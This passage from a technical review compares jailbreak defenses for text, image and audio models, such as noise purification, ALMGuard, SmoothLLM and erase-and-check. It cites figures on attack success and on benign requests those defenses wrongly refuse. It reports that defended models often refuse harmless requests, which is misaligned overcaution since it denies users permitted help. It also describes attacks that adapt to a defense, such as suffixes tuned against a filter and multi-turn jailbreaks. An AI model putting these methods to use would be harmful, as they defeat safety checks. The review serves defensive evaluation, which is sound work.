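| Noise reduction | 99.2% | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| White noise, weakest | 97.6% | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| White noise, medium | 98.6% | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| White noise, strongest | 95.9% | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |

Noise reduction beat every level of white noise in all four columns. The first column may overstate protection, especially with strong noise, because the judge checked only for stock phrases. A meaningless answer to a misheard request could count as a stopped attack.

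Djanibekov and colleagues' own defense works inside the model, replacing the internal values that an attack disturbs most with values from a cleaned recording. Replacing 5% of these values in the language model stopped 96.3% of attacks and left answer quality at 6.80. But in the attack tests, the replacement values came from the unaltered recordings, which an operator wouldn't have. The quality tests used noise reduction instead, so the two results come from different systems.

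There is less evidence on compression. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) found that MP3 and AAC compression and another audio filter all made its attack less successful, but the attack still worked more than 20% of the time. *I am bad* (2025) found that degrading the audio did not reliably weaken the attacks it tested.

### Adding a signal that triggers refusals

ALMGuard adds the same fixed pattern to every spectrogram. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, assume that a safety-trained model already has internal pathways leading to refusal and that the right sound can activate them. They build the pattern as follows:

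1. They take 50 spoken harmful requests and apply three attacks to them.
2. They measure how strongly each of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands affects refusals and how strongly it affects transcription.
3. They keep the 48 bands with the highest ratio of the first effect to the second.
4. They adjust a 30-second pattern in those bands until the model becomes likely to reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request."

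The score for band f in step 3 is

s_f = g_f(refusal) / (g_f(transcription) + ε)

where each g is the average size of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the band affects that task, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Choosing bands this way matters a great deal. On Qwen2-Audio, a pattern across all 128 bands raised the word error rate from 6.85% to 26.85%, while the 48-band pattern raised it only to 8.70%.

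Jin and colleagues compared ALMGuard with white noise and two other simple forms of purification, smoothing and resampling. Smoothing averages neighboring values in the waveform. Resampling reduces the recording from 16,000 to 14,000 values per second and then converts it back, which removes the highest frequencies. The table shows average attack success rates on four open models.

| Attack | No defense | White noise | Smoothing | Resampling | ALMGuard |
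|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned signal at the end | 53.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 4.6% |
| Tuned signal throughout | 68.5% | 22.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 7.8% |
| Tuned signal at the start | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| PAIR prompts read aloud | 39.1% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| PAP prompts read aloud | 41.2% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 36.0% |

ALMGuard stopped the most attacks in every row, but it was trained on the first two attacks and PAIR. The figures are also averages, and results varied widely between models. White noise cut the success rate of signals at the end of a recording from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on Llama-Omni.

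The effect on ordinary use also varied by model:

| Defense | Word errors, Qwen2-Audio | Word errors, Lyra-Base | Answer quality, Qwen2-Audio | Answer quality, Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.85% | 9.03% | 6.25 | 7.26 |
| White noise | 12.14% | 10.99% | 5.65 | 7.27 |
| Smoothing | 8.72% | 9.23% | 5.55 | 7.23 |
| Resampling | 7.85% | 9.10% | 5.85 | 7.28 |
| ALMGuard | 8.70% | 7.87% | 5.69 | 6.02 |

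On Qwen2.5-Omni, the strongest of the four models, ALMGuard protected better than white noise against tuned signals overall. However, it lowered answer quality by 17%, while white noise left quality unchanged. ALMGuard stopped every attack with a tuned signal throughout the recording or at the start, whereas 5.2% and 17.4% of these attacks, respectively, still worked with white noise. When the signal came at the end, white noise cut the success rate from 26.4% to 1.4%, and ALMGuard cut it to 1.7%. Jin and colleagues used all 128 bands for ALMGuard on this model because fewer bands did not stop PAIR prompts, but those prompts still succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 60.4% without a defense.

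The study doesn't report a false refusal rate for ALMGuard. This is a serious gap because the defense alters every recording, including harmless ones, by adding a pattern designed to cause refusals. Some of the lost answer quality on Qwen2.5-Omni may come from refusals, but the scores don't show how much.

Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the pattern should work on new attacks. With probability 1 − α, the average loss (a measure of how far the model is from refusing) is at most the average on n samples plus √(ln(2/α) / 2n). The bound requires a pattern chosen independently of the samples, but ALMGuard tunes its pattern on them. It also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the samples, and attackers have no reason to keep to that distribution. The evidence that ALMGuard works on new attacks therefore comes from the test results.

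ALMGuard adds almost no delay because the pattern is built in advance. But building it requires access to the model's internals, so an operator can't do it for a closed model.

### SmoothGuard

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a smoothing defense for images and audio. The defense leaves written text unchanged because altering it severely hurt performance.

1. The defense makes nine noisy copies of the image or recording and keeps the original as a tenth version.
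2. The model answers the user's prompt once with each version.
3. A text encoder turns the ten answers into vectors.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into two groups by similarity.
5. The defense returns the answer closest to the center of the larger group.

The larger group should contain the answers that the attack failed to influence. But SmoothGuard has no judge, so if most of the ten answers are harmful, the user will probably get a harmful one, as with SmoothLLM.

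Su and colleagues tested SmoothGuard only on images and left audio for future work. They paired harmful prompts with an image optimized to jailbreak the model. SmoothGuard cut the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA 1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA, the rate fell from 51.3% to 16.9% for fraud but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content.

SmoothGuard slightly improved Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on benign yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures and slightly reduced LLaVA's. The recommended noise level for images, a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2, probably wouldn't suit audio. On a waveform with values from −1 to 1, noise at that level would be about as loud as ordinary speech and ten times as strong as the noise Jin and colleagues used.

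### Harmful requests in plain speech

If a person simply asks a harmful question aloud, the recording has no hidden signal to remove. The harm is in the meaning, as it is with persuasive text prompts. Noise strong enough to obscure "bomb" would also obscure many words that ordinary users need the model to understand.

Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. White noise hardly changed the success rate of spoken PAIR prompts, and PAP prompts succeeded slightly more often with noise than without. ALMGuard worked somewhat better as a defense because it pushes the model toward refusal, which doesn't depend on finding a hidden signal.

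*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* tested attacks that combine ordinary speech and other sounds. The attacks succeeded 66% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety guardrails on. The recordings contain no tuned noise, so purification would have nothing to remove.

### A standard from ten open models

In a May 2026 study, Feng and colleagues measured both protection and false refusals in ten open audio models. They tested the models on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, with an input guard, with a defensive prompt, and with neither. The input guard is a safety filter for recordings, and the defensive prompt is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally.

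| Measure | No defense | Input guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request read aloud | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Any of 20 voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Any of 20 sound edits | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average attack success | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
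| Benign requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The averages include the first row, where the request has no jailbreak. Without that row, they are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

Neither defense perturbs the input, so the study doesn't directly test how well noise works. Its results do provide a baseline for comparing noise on the same requests, using both attack success and false refusals. Noise would probably do badly on this test, because none of the attacks uses a tuned signal that noise could disrupt.

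The input guard blocked explicit jailbreak wording but barely affected attacks that tried many voices. *SARSteer* also found that defensive prompts make audio models refuse benign speech, and *JALMBench* found that the more effective prompt-based defenses tend to reduce usefulness more.

The trade-off was much better on some models than others. On MiDashengLM, the defensive prompt cut average attack success from 32.0% to 10.7%, while false refusals rose from 5% to 14%. On Voxtral Small, it cut attack success from 54.0% to 17.2%, but false refusals rose from 1% to 51%.

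*AEGIS* (September 2026), a newer defense, checks the model's middle layers for signs of risk and intervenes in later layers only when it finds them. In principle, this should cause fewer false refusals than a defensive prompt, which applies to every request.

### Accents, quiet speech and poor microphones

Audio noise may hurt some speakers much more than others. Djanibekov and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they added white noise to two sets of LibriSpeech recordings. The weakest noise raised the word error rate by 4.6 percentage points on the easier set and 16.1 points on the harder one. The harder set contains speakers whom an earlier speech recognizer had transcribed less accurately, so the noise did more harm to speakers who were already hard to transcribe.

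The results aren't broken down by accent, volume or microphone, so they don't show which speakers lose most. Speakers whose accents are rare in a model's training data would plausibly lose more, because the model has probably learned less reliably how words sound in those accents and so would be worse at filling in what the noise hides.

The effect on quiet speech probably depends on how the operator sets the noise level. Jin and colleagues added noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. If a speaker's typical amplitude is 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 dB, but at an amplitude of 0.02 it is 6 dB. Peri and colleagues scaled the noise to the recording, so a quieter speaker gets quieter noise. Their method should be fairer to quiet speakers, although neither study tested this.

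Added noise could also hide speech recorded on poor microphones, because those recordings already contain hiss or distortion. Resampling might do less harm, because reducing a recording to 14,000 values per second removes frequencies above 7,000 hertz, which many cheap microphones and phone lines barely capture anyway. Both points are also conjectures.

Most of the attack tests can't settle these questions because they use synthetic voices. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings may not represent natural accents, background noise or real microphones. *AudioGuard* (2026) argues that turning text prompts into synthetic speech doesn't meaningfully test the safety problems specific to audio. Measuring how much the defense worsens responses for different speakers would require recording real people with varied accents and equipment as they ask the same benign questions, then comparing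 the responses with and without the defense.

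## How the defenses hold against attackers who know them

Most of the attack success rates above come from prompts that researchers prepared against an undefended model and then tried on a defended one. Real attackers may know about the defense, and even those who don't can send it prompts and read the replies. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack, and Robey and colleagues call such attacks the gold standard for testing robustness.

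### Why prepared attacks flatter a defense

A prompt prepared for an undefended model only has to get past that model's safety training. If it fails against a defended system, that may just be because nobody has looked for a prompt that gets past both the safety training and the defense.

Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter in front of Llama 3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests and a strengthened version of GCG. When the attack targeted only the model, it succeeded against the filtered system 8.0% of the time. When it targeted the model and filter together with the same amount of search, it succeeded 88.0% of the time, and a longer search raised this to 99.3%. A perplexity filter stops ordinary GCG almost completely, but it gives hardly any protection against an attacker with full access who accounts for the filter.

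Leaving out any one of three other features of the attack cut its success from 88.0% to between 9% and 43%. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the attack was poorly built. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which examined earlier defenses, mostly for image classifiers, also concluded that small differences in how researchers implement an attack can decide whether it works.

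### How randomness can hide a weakness

An automated attack searches for a working prompt by trying changes and keeping those that seem to help. A randomized defense alters the same prompt differently each time, so chance can make a useless change look helpful or hide the benefit of a good one. The search may stall even though a prompt exists that would get through nearly every time. In that case, a better search would lower the defense's score even if the defense stayed the same.

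Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that some defenses look strong only because they obstruct the attacker's calculations. Claims about diffusion purification later needed a similar correction. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined the usual tests and recommended a more reliable procedure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites work that found the original gains were overestimated, including one estimate of 45.83% accuracy under attack. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure with a more computationally demanding attack. With five cleaning steps, one version classified 92.38% of clean images correctly but only 42.16% of attacked ones.

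*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that one unlucky random draw can make an attack seem to work even when the defense is right on average, so it averages about 150 draws per image. Averaging suits a classifier better than a chatbot, because one harmful answer from a chatbot does damage even if it refuses the next 149 attempts.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether unpredictability itself protects image classifiers. They attacked three randomized defenses, along with versions of each that used the same noise every time. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote covered about five noisy copies of the image. For DiffPure, accuracy under attack was 88% with random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but alternating between three fixed patterns matched the random version.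 These figures are probably too high, given the later tests of diffusion purification, but they suggest that most of the protection came from cleaning the image rather than from unpredictability.

The same check would be useful for SmoothLLM. If it protected just as well with fixed edits, researchers could test it without the edits changing from run to run. If it protected much less well, the random version's good scores would need another explanation.

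### Adaptive GCG against SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues tried to adapt GCG to their own defense, SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's character edits and vote don't provide, so they ran the attack on a stand-in that does and then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. When SmoothLLM used ten copies of the prompt, these suffixes worked no better than ones made for an undefended model.

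This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM withstands adaptive attacks. A suffix tuned to the stand-in may fail because the stand-in differs from the real defense, and the perplexity-filter test shows how much less often an attack can succeed when it targets the wrong system. The abstract still describes SmoothLLM as "resistant against adaptive GCG attacks".

### Attacks that learn from the replies

PAIR needs no gradients because it revises its prompts based on the target's replies. Lin and colleagues first ran it against undefended models and tried the finished prompts on each defense, then ran it directly against the defended systems. The table shows attack success rates for the prepared prompts from the first test, followed by those for the adaptive prompts from the second. SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing use their learned policies in these results.

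| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | 6% → 12% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 6% → 8% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% |
| SemanticSmooth | 22% → 28% | 4% → 4% | 14% → 16% | 24% → 22% |
| DR-Smoothing | 20% → 22% | 2% → 2% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% |

Every PAIR rate in the paper is an even number, which suggests 50 test requests. If so, DR-Smoothing's rise on Vicuna amounts to one request and SmoothLLM's to four, and either could be due to chance. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because across the seven defenses and four models, 20 of the 28 rates rose, seven stayed the same and one fell. Adaptation therefore seems to have helped PAIR a little.

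This adaptation was mild, though, because PAIR adjusts to the defended system's responses but doesn't exploit how the defense works. Lin and colleagues adapted only PAIR because their defense isn't differentiable, which rules out an ordinary adaptive GCG attack.

Wang and colleagues included SmoothLLM in a 2025 comparison of safeguards on Llama 3 8B. Three of their attacks, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, sent prompts to the defended system and adjusted to the results. LLM-Fuzzer varies handwritten templates, and X-Teaming works over several turns of conversation. Each attack used 100 harmful requests and counted as successful only if GPT-4o rated the answer at the highest harm score. The GCG column shows results for suffixes prepared for the undefended model. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are safety filters, here applied to the prompt.

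| Safeguard | GCG, prepared | TAP | LLM-Fuzzer | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 49% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 14% | 50% | 85% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 3% | 0% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 3% | 1% | 92% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the prepared suffixes but made no real difference against TAP or LLM-Fuzzer, and its six-point advantage against X-Teaming could be due to chance. The filters did much better against the two single-turn adaptive attacks but also failed against X-Teaming. Adaptation may not be the main reason for SmoothLLM's poor results, because these attacks also use readable wording, which character edits rarely disrupt. In the same study, SmoothLLM also didn't help against 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected online, which succeeded 7.8% of the time without it and 11.5% with it.

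Averaged over nine attacks, the success rate was higher with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no safeguard (23.7%). One set of prepared multi-turn prompts accounts for the whole gap, with a success rate that rose from 22.7% without a safeguard to 89.3% with SmoothLLM. The study also reports that 89.3% of these prompts got past SmoothLLM, which would mean that every prompt that got past received the highest harm score. A scoring error seems possible. Without that attack, the average success rate is slightly lower with SmoothLLM (23.0%) than with no safeguard (23.8%).

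### Attacks with full access

Chen and colleagues ran the hardest of these tests. Their attacker knew everything about the model and the defense and could add 20 tokens to each of 50 AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of attacked requests that each system refused, first with suffixes prepared for the undefended model and then with suffixes adapted to the defense. The prepared suffixes always worked when there was no defense.

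| Defense | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Added examples of refusals | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Added safety reminder | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| Added protective text, tuned in advance | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
| Random token replacement | 92% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 82% |
| Random masking | 86% → 86% | 100% → 88% | 100% → 80% |
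| SmoothLLM (adaptive only) | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The fixed and random defenses looked about equally good against prepared suffixes. Under the adaptive attack, the fixed defenses fell to between 0% and 2%, while random token noise and masking stayed at 80% to 88%.

The judge only searched replies for stock refusal phrases, so it would count confused replies as successful attacks. This may partly explain why SmoothLLM did worse than the token-level defenses, which have a second model repair the text first. SmoothLLM's 62% on Vicuna comes from only 50 requests, so its margin of error is about 13 points.

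The gap between fixed and random defenses could mean that randomness gives practical protection. The search that beat the fixed defenses on nearly every request failed on most requests when the defense was random. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found a similar effect with images. Adaptive attacks defeated all three randomized defenses in its tests, but more randomness forced the attacker to work harder. Few real attackers have the access that Chen and colleagues allowed, and the extra work may deter many of those who do.

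Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They call their robustness figures for random defenses loose upper limits and expect the true values to be much lower, because randomness may have kept the search from finding suffixes that exist. For example, they say that 20 tokens requesting a refusal and an explanation of the danger could make a harmful request look safe to a filter. That example doesn't fit this test well, since the attack would fail if the model followed the suffix and refused. But the history of image defenses gives good reason to share their general concern.

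The certificates do little to show whether these defenses hold against attackers who know them. They cover only a filter's label, and the average radius for random token replacement on Llama 3 is 6.41 tokens, far short of a 20-token suffix. For SmoothLLM's character edits, the average is 5.26 characters, about one word. For a 20-token attack on Llama 3 with random token replacement, the share of attacks stopped has a measured upper limit of 82% and a guaranteed minimum of effectively zero, so the defense could stop most such attacks or almost none.

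### Images and audio

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP, their image-cleaning defense, against adaptive attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on LLaVA 1.5 and OpenFlamingo. They report that it held up well on image captioning and questions about images. They attribute this to its unpredictable number of noise steps, which makes the defense's gradients hard to approximate and would make a thorough attack extremely slow. Those difficulties also apply to the attacks used in the test, which is a reason to be more cautious about the result. The attacks also aimed to produce wrong answers rather than harmful ones.

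Papers on image defenses can report more than one adaptive result to guard against this problem. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tested its own randomized classifier against several kinds of attack. Accuracy kept falling as one attack ran longer, reaching 76.10% after 100 steps, compared with 86.81% on clean images. The paper warns that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further, and doesn't present its standard randomized test as a worst case.

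Djanibekov and colleagues found that noise reduction stopped nearly all audio attacks, but this result doesn't show how well the filter would work against recordings tuned to survive it. Testing that would require rebuilding each recording with the filter in place.

### Newer models and remaining gaps

The adaptive jailbreak tests above used models released in 2024 or earlier. Pratap and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026, but deliberately used public prompts from attackers who didn't know which defense they faced. Besides SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, they tested SemanticSmooth and self-denoised smoothing. SemanticSmooth raised the attack success rate from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite 4.1. Self-denoised smoothing, which masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps, halved Granite's rate to 28% but raised Phi-4's to 36%. Pratap and colleagues suggest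 that filling the gaps in a role-play tends to restore the role-play.

An adaptive attacker could send these same public prompts, so a defense that fails against them can hardly be called robust to adaptive attacks. Success against them is weaker evidence of robustness. DeepSeek-R1 refused every single-turn prompt without a defense, but attacks that spread a request over four turns succeeded in 75.7% of conversations, even with a conversation monitor running. Pratap and colleagues didn't test the perturbation defenses against those multi-turn attacks.

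Several other combinations of defense and adaptive attack remain untested. Lin and colleagues tested DR-Smoothing adaptively only with PAIR, although Chen and colleagues' attack on SmoothLLM shows that a full-access test doesn't require a differentiable defense. RESTA's published results come from stored prompts made for undefended models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* names two text-cleaning defenses as practical candidates for adaptive testing: MaskPure, which randomly masks and refills tokens, and DiffuseDef.

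These tests also use old attacker models. Wang and colleagues used Vicuna 13B, a model from 2023, to write TAP's prompts, and Qwen2.5 32B to run X-Teaming. A current model would probably improve its prompts more after each refusal, so even tests that let the attacker adapt may understate what an attacker could do in late 2026.

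## What benign users lose

Input-perturbation defenses can cost benign users in several ways, and each cost comes from a different design choice.

| Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmless request | A filter or vote rejects the prompt because of how its altered copies read |
| A worse answer | The model answers an altered copy instead of the original |
| Delay and computing cost | The system runs a model on many copies, and may also rewrite and judge them |
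| Uneven effects | Every prompt gets the same treatment, although some tolerate changes much better than others |

Erase-and-check gives the model the original prompt, so an accepted request gets an undamaged answer, but a single suspicious fragment is enough for a refusal. Standard SmoothLLM, by contrast, has no refusal step of its own, but the model always answers a damaged copy of the prompt. Benchmark accuracy counts both refusals and bad answers as failures, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

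### Damage to numbers and code

Suppose a customer gives a chatbot a 12-digit order number, and the defense replaces 10% of the message's characters at random. Each digit has a 90% chance of staying the same, so the chance that the whole number does is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If the defense replaces 5%, the chance is 0.95¹², or about 54%. At 10%, SmoothLLM will therefore usually answer using a wrong order number, no matter how many altered copies of the message it makes.

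If ten of the 100 possible replacement characters are digits, about 4% of copies of the prompt contain a wrong order number that still has 12 digits. The model could then answer confidently about someone else's order, whereas a stray letter would at least make the error visible.

Ordinary words tolerate more damage than numbers, because a model can restore "fl!ing" from context. Newer models will probably restore more words than the 2023 models used in most tests, but no model can work out a random digit from its neighbors. Code falls in between, because a model can often repair a misspelled keyword but not a changed constant. A 40-character line of code survives intact only 1.5% of the time when 10% of characters are changed, and 13% of the time when 5% are.

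Rewriting damages prompts differently. It is unlikely to change a number, but it may reword an exact phrase or drop a formatting instruction, as with the poem about missed classes.

### The text methods side by side

Lin and colleagues compared the main text defenses on the same models and prompts in their May 2026 paper on DR-Smoothing. The first three result columns show attack success rates on Vicuna, using prompts prepared for the undefended model, and the other columns show accuracy on IFEval. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies. "Random" and "learned" describe how the defense chooses its rewrites.

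| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Accuracy, Vicuna | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 37.7% | 36.2% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |
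| SemanticSmooth, random | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 25.2% | 21.3% | 42.5% | 52.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% | 30.9% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| DR-Smoothing, random | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% | 33.6% | 58.0% | 61.2% |

With SmoothLLM, the three open models lost about half of their correct answers and GPT-3.5 lost 30%. DR-Smoothing with a learned policy reduced correct answers by only 3% to 8% and stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM. Erase-and-check stopped the most PAIR attacks on Vicuna but reduced accuracy about as much as SmoothLLM.

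Lin and colleagues' own method won the comparison, and the newest model they tested dates from 2024. The comparison also favors the learned policies because their training rewards useful answers to benign prompts, which SmoothLLM's design doesn't include. Lin and colleagues don't state which settings they used for SmoothLLM in this comparison. Much of the advantage comes from the policy. With random choices, DR-Smoothing preserved less accuracy than SemanticSmooth did with a learned policy.

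DR-Smoothing's loss of accuracy is hard to explain. Under its published rule, the model answers the original wording of any request that passes the vote, so almost all the lost accuracy should come from false refusals. With random repairs, the defense lost a fifth of Vicuna's correct answers. This implies that it refused about one in five ordinary writing tasks, each time because the model refused at least half of the repaired copies. Yet undefended Vicuna refused only 9% of the deliberately borderline requests in a test by Chao and colleagues. Perhaps the judge misclassified normal answers as refusals, or perhaps the accuracy tests didn't follow the published rule.

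### Conflicting tests of erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues reported that 97% to 98% of safe prompts passed erase-and-check. In the comparison above, the same defense lost half of Vicuna's correct answers. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Kumar and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 520 written by ChatGPT, with 120 of them used for DistilBERT | 541 IFEval instructions |
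| Safety filter | Llama 2 or a trained DistilBERT | Not stated |
| Most tokens erased | 20 | Not stated |
| What counts as success | The defense labels the prompt safe | The answer follows the instruction |

Chao and colleagues measured refusals of their 100 borderline requests and found that none of the defenses they tested, including erase-and-check, raised refusals substantially. Vicuna is the better test because it refused only 9% of these requests without a defense, while Llama 2 already refused more than 60% and had less room to get worse. The paper on Certified Semantic Smoothing reports that erase-and-check lowered benign accuracy from 96.5% to 88.5%.

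The largest loss came on IFEval, which consists mostly of harmless writing tasks, even though borderline requests should cause the most false alarms. The difficulty of the prompts therefore doesn't explain the disagreement.

The filter is a more likely cause. Kumar and colleagues' Llama 2 filter flags a text unless the model's reply contains a phrase such as "Not harmful". IFEval prompts are full of instructions about how to reply, so a small model might follow them instead of giving a label, and the defense would then count the text as harmful. With 21 checks per prompt and independent errors, a filter that makes this mistake 3.2% of the time would reject about half of all prompts.

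Another possibility is that the models in Lin and colleagues' test answered shortened prompts. Erase-and-check lost 49% of the correct answers on Vicuna, 53% on Llama 2, 44% on Qwen2.5 and 25% on GPT-3.5. A single filter shared by all four models would have rejected the same prompts each time, so the losses would be similar. Instead they closely follow SmoothLLM's losses of 48%, 54%, 49% and 30%, which come from answering damaged text. Lin and colleagues also blame the loss on disrupting the prompt without repairing it, but the published erase-and-check leaves the prompt that the model answers intact. The pattern could also arise if each model served as its own filter, since weaker models would make more labeling errors.

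Kumar and colleagues' figures are therefore a reasonable estimate for short, plain requests and a filter prepared to handle prompt fragments. They provide little evidence about other filters or longer prompts. The halved accuracy is weak evidence about erase-and-check as published, because the missing details could explain it.

### Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful

*You Can’t Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how seven jailbreak defenses affect ordinary use of seven models. In one example, a Llama model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a "nop sled", a computer security term, but refused to answer it with a jailbreak defense in place.

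SmoothLLM was the only defense in the study that randomly perturbs prompts. Three others add safety text to the prompt; one of them, Self-Reminder, reminds the model to put safety first. The rest were a perplexity filter and two kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers measured accuracy on 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects. They measured false refusals on 500 prompts that sound harmful, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito, half labeled "harmless" and half "controversial".

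| Model | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, SmoothLLM | False refusals, no defense | False refusals, SmoothLLM | False refusals, Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 48% | 47% | 11% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 31% | 46% | 60% | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 66% | 65% | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| Mistral 0.2 | 18% | 18% | 7% | 10% | 22% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 54% | 54% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 65% | 8% | 15% | 38% |
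| GPT-4 | 77% | 77% | 9% | 12% | 22% |

SmoothLLM hardly affected accuracy in this study, but it raised the average false refusal rate from 15% to 24%. Random typos could cause refusals by hiding the word that makes a request harmless. For example, in a question about how to kill a mosquito, 10% noise would leave "kill" intact but damage "mosquito" in about 37% of copies.

The unchanged accuracy is surprising because the SmoothLLM paper reported clear losses on multiple-choice questions at only 5% noise. The test setup probably explains it. Mai and colleagues ran the original prompt alongside two copies with 10% of characters changed and evaluated the answers together, but they don't say how they combined them. If a correct answer to the original prompt was enough to count the question as correct, the test would hide most of the loss in accuracy.

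The same setup may have inflated false refusals. If one refusal among three answers counted as a refusal overall, and the answers were independent, Vicuna's undefended rate of 11% would rise to about 30% even if the typos had no effect. That is almost exactly the measured rate, but the same calculation overestimates the rates for the other models.

SmoothLLM cut attack success from 41% to 33%, averaged over the six attacks and seven models that Mai and colleagues tested. They also combined accuracy, attack success and false refusals into one index from 0 to 1. SmoothLLM scored 0.64 and no defense scored 0.63, so by this measure the gain in safety barely outweighed the extra refusals.

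In their 2025 survey of safeguards, Wang and colleagues tested 13 setups on Llama 3 8B, with SmoothLLM swapping 10% of characters. The benign prompts were 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench that seem toxic. The highest false positive rate was 8.3% on AlpacaEval and 22.1% on OR-Bench.

Wang and colleagues list SmoothLLM among the safeguards with comparatively high false positive rates. Their OR-Bench scoring places it about halfway between the best and worst safeguards, which implies a false positive rate of at least 11%. Llama 3 may have refused some of these prompts even without SmoothLLM. The safety filter WildGuard had a similar rate when used on prompts but stopped far more of the single-turn attacks, so an operator willing to accept that many false positives would get more protection from WildGuard.

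Ordinary benchmarks can miss this cost. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses on diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. With Self-Reminder or RPO, which both add protective text, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, math and coding questions on average. On XSTest, whose benign prompts resemble unsafe ones, the models refused 12% without a defense, and the rate rose by 8 percentage points with Self-Reminder and 16 with RPO. The paper reports no such test for the perturbation methods covered here. A low refusal rate on IFEval or MMLU would therefore be poor evidence that a perturbation defense handles borderline requests well.

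### Delay and computing cost

Published delays for SmoothLLM vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that most safeguards, apparently including SmoothLLM, added no more than about half a second on data-center GPUs. Mai and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.83 seconds with two copies of the prompt. Robey and colleagues reported total times of 3.5 to 4.5 seconds per prompt, depending on the number of copies. *SelfDefend* (2024), which presents a competing defense, reported an average added delay of 21.8 seconds, the longest of any defense it compared.

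These times can depend on the length of the answers, the hardware, the number of copies, and whether the copies run in parallel or one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, so a company that pays per token still pays for every copy.

The next table shows how many model runs one accepted prompt requires, assuming ten copies for the voting methods and up to 20 erased tokens for erase-and-check.

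| Defense | Filter checks | Rewrites | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
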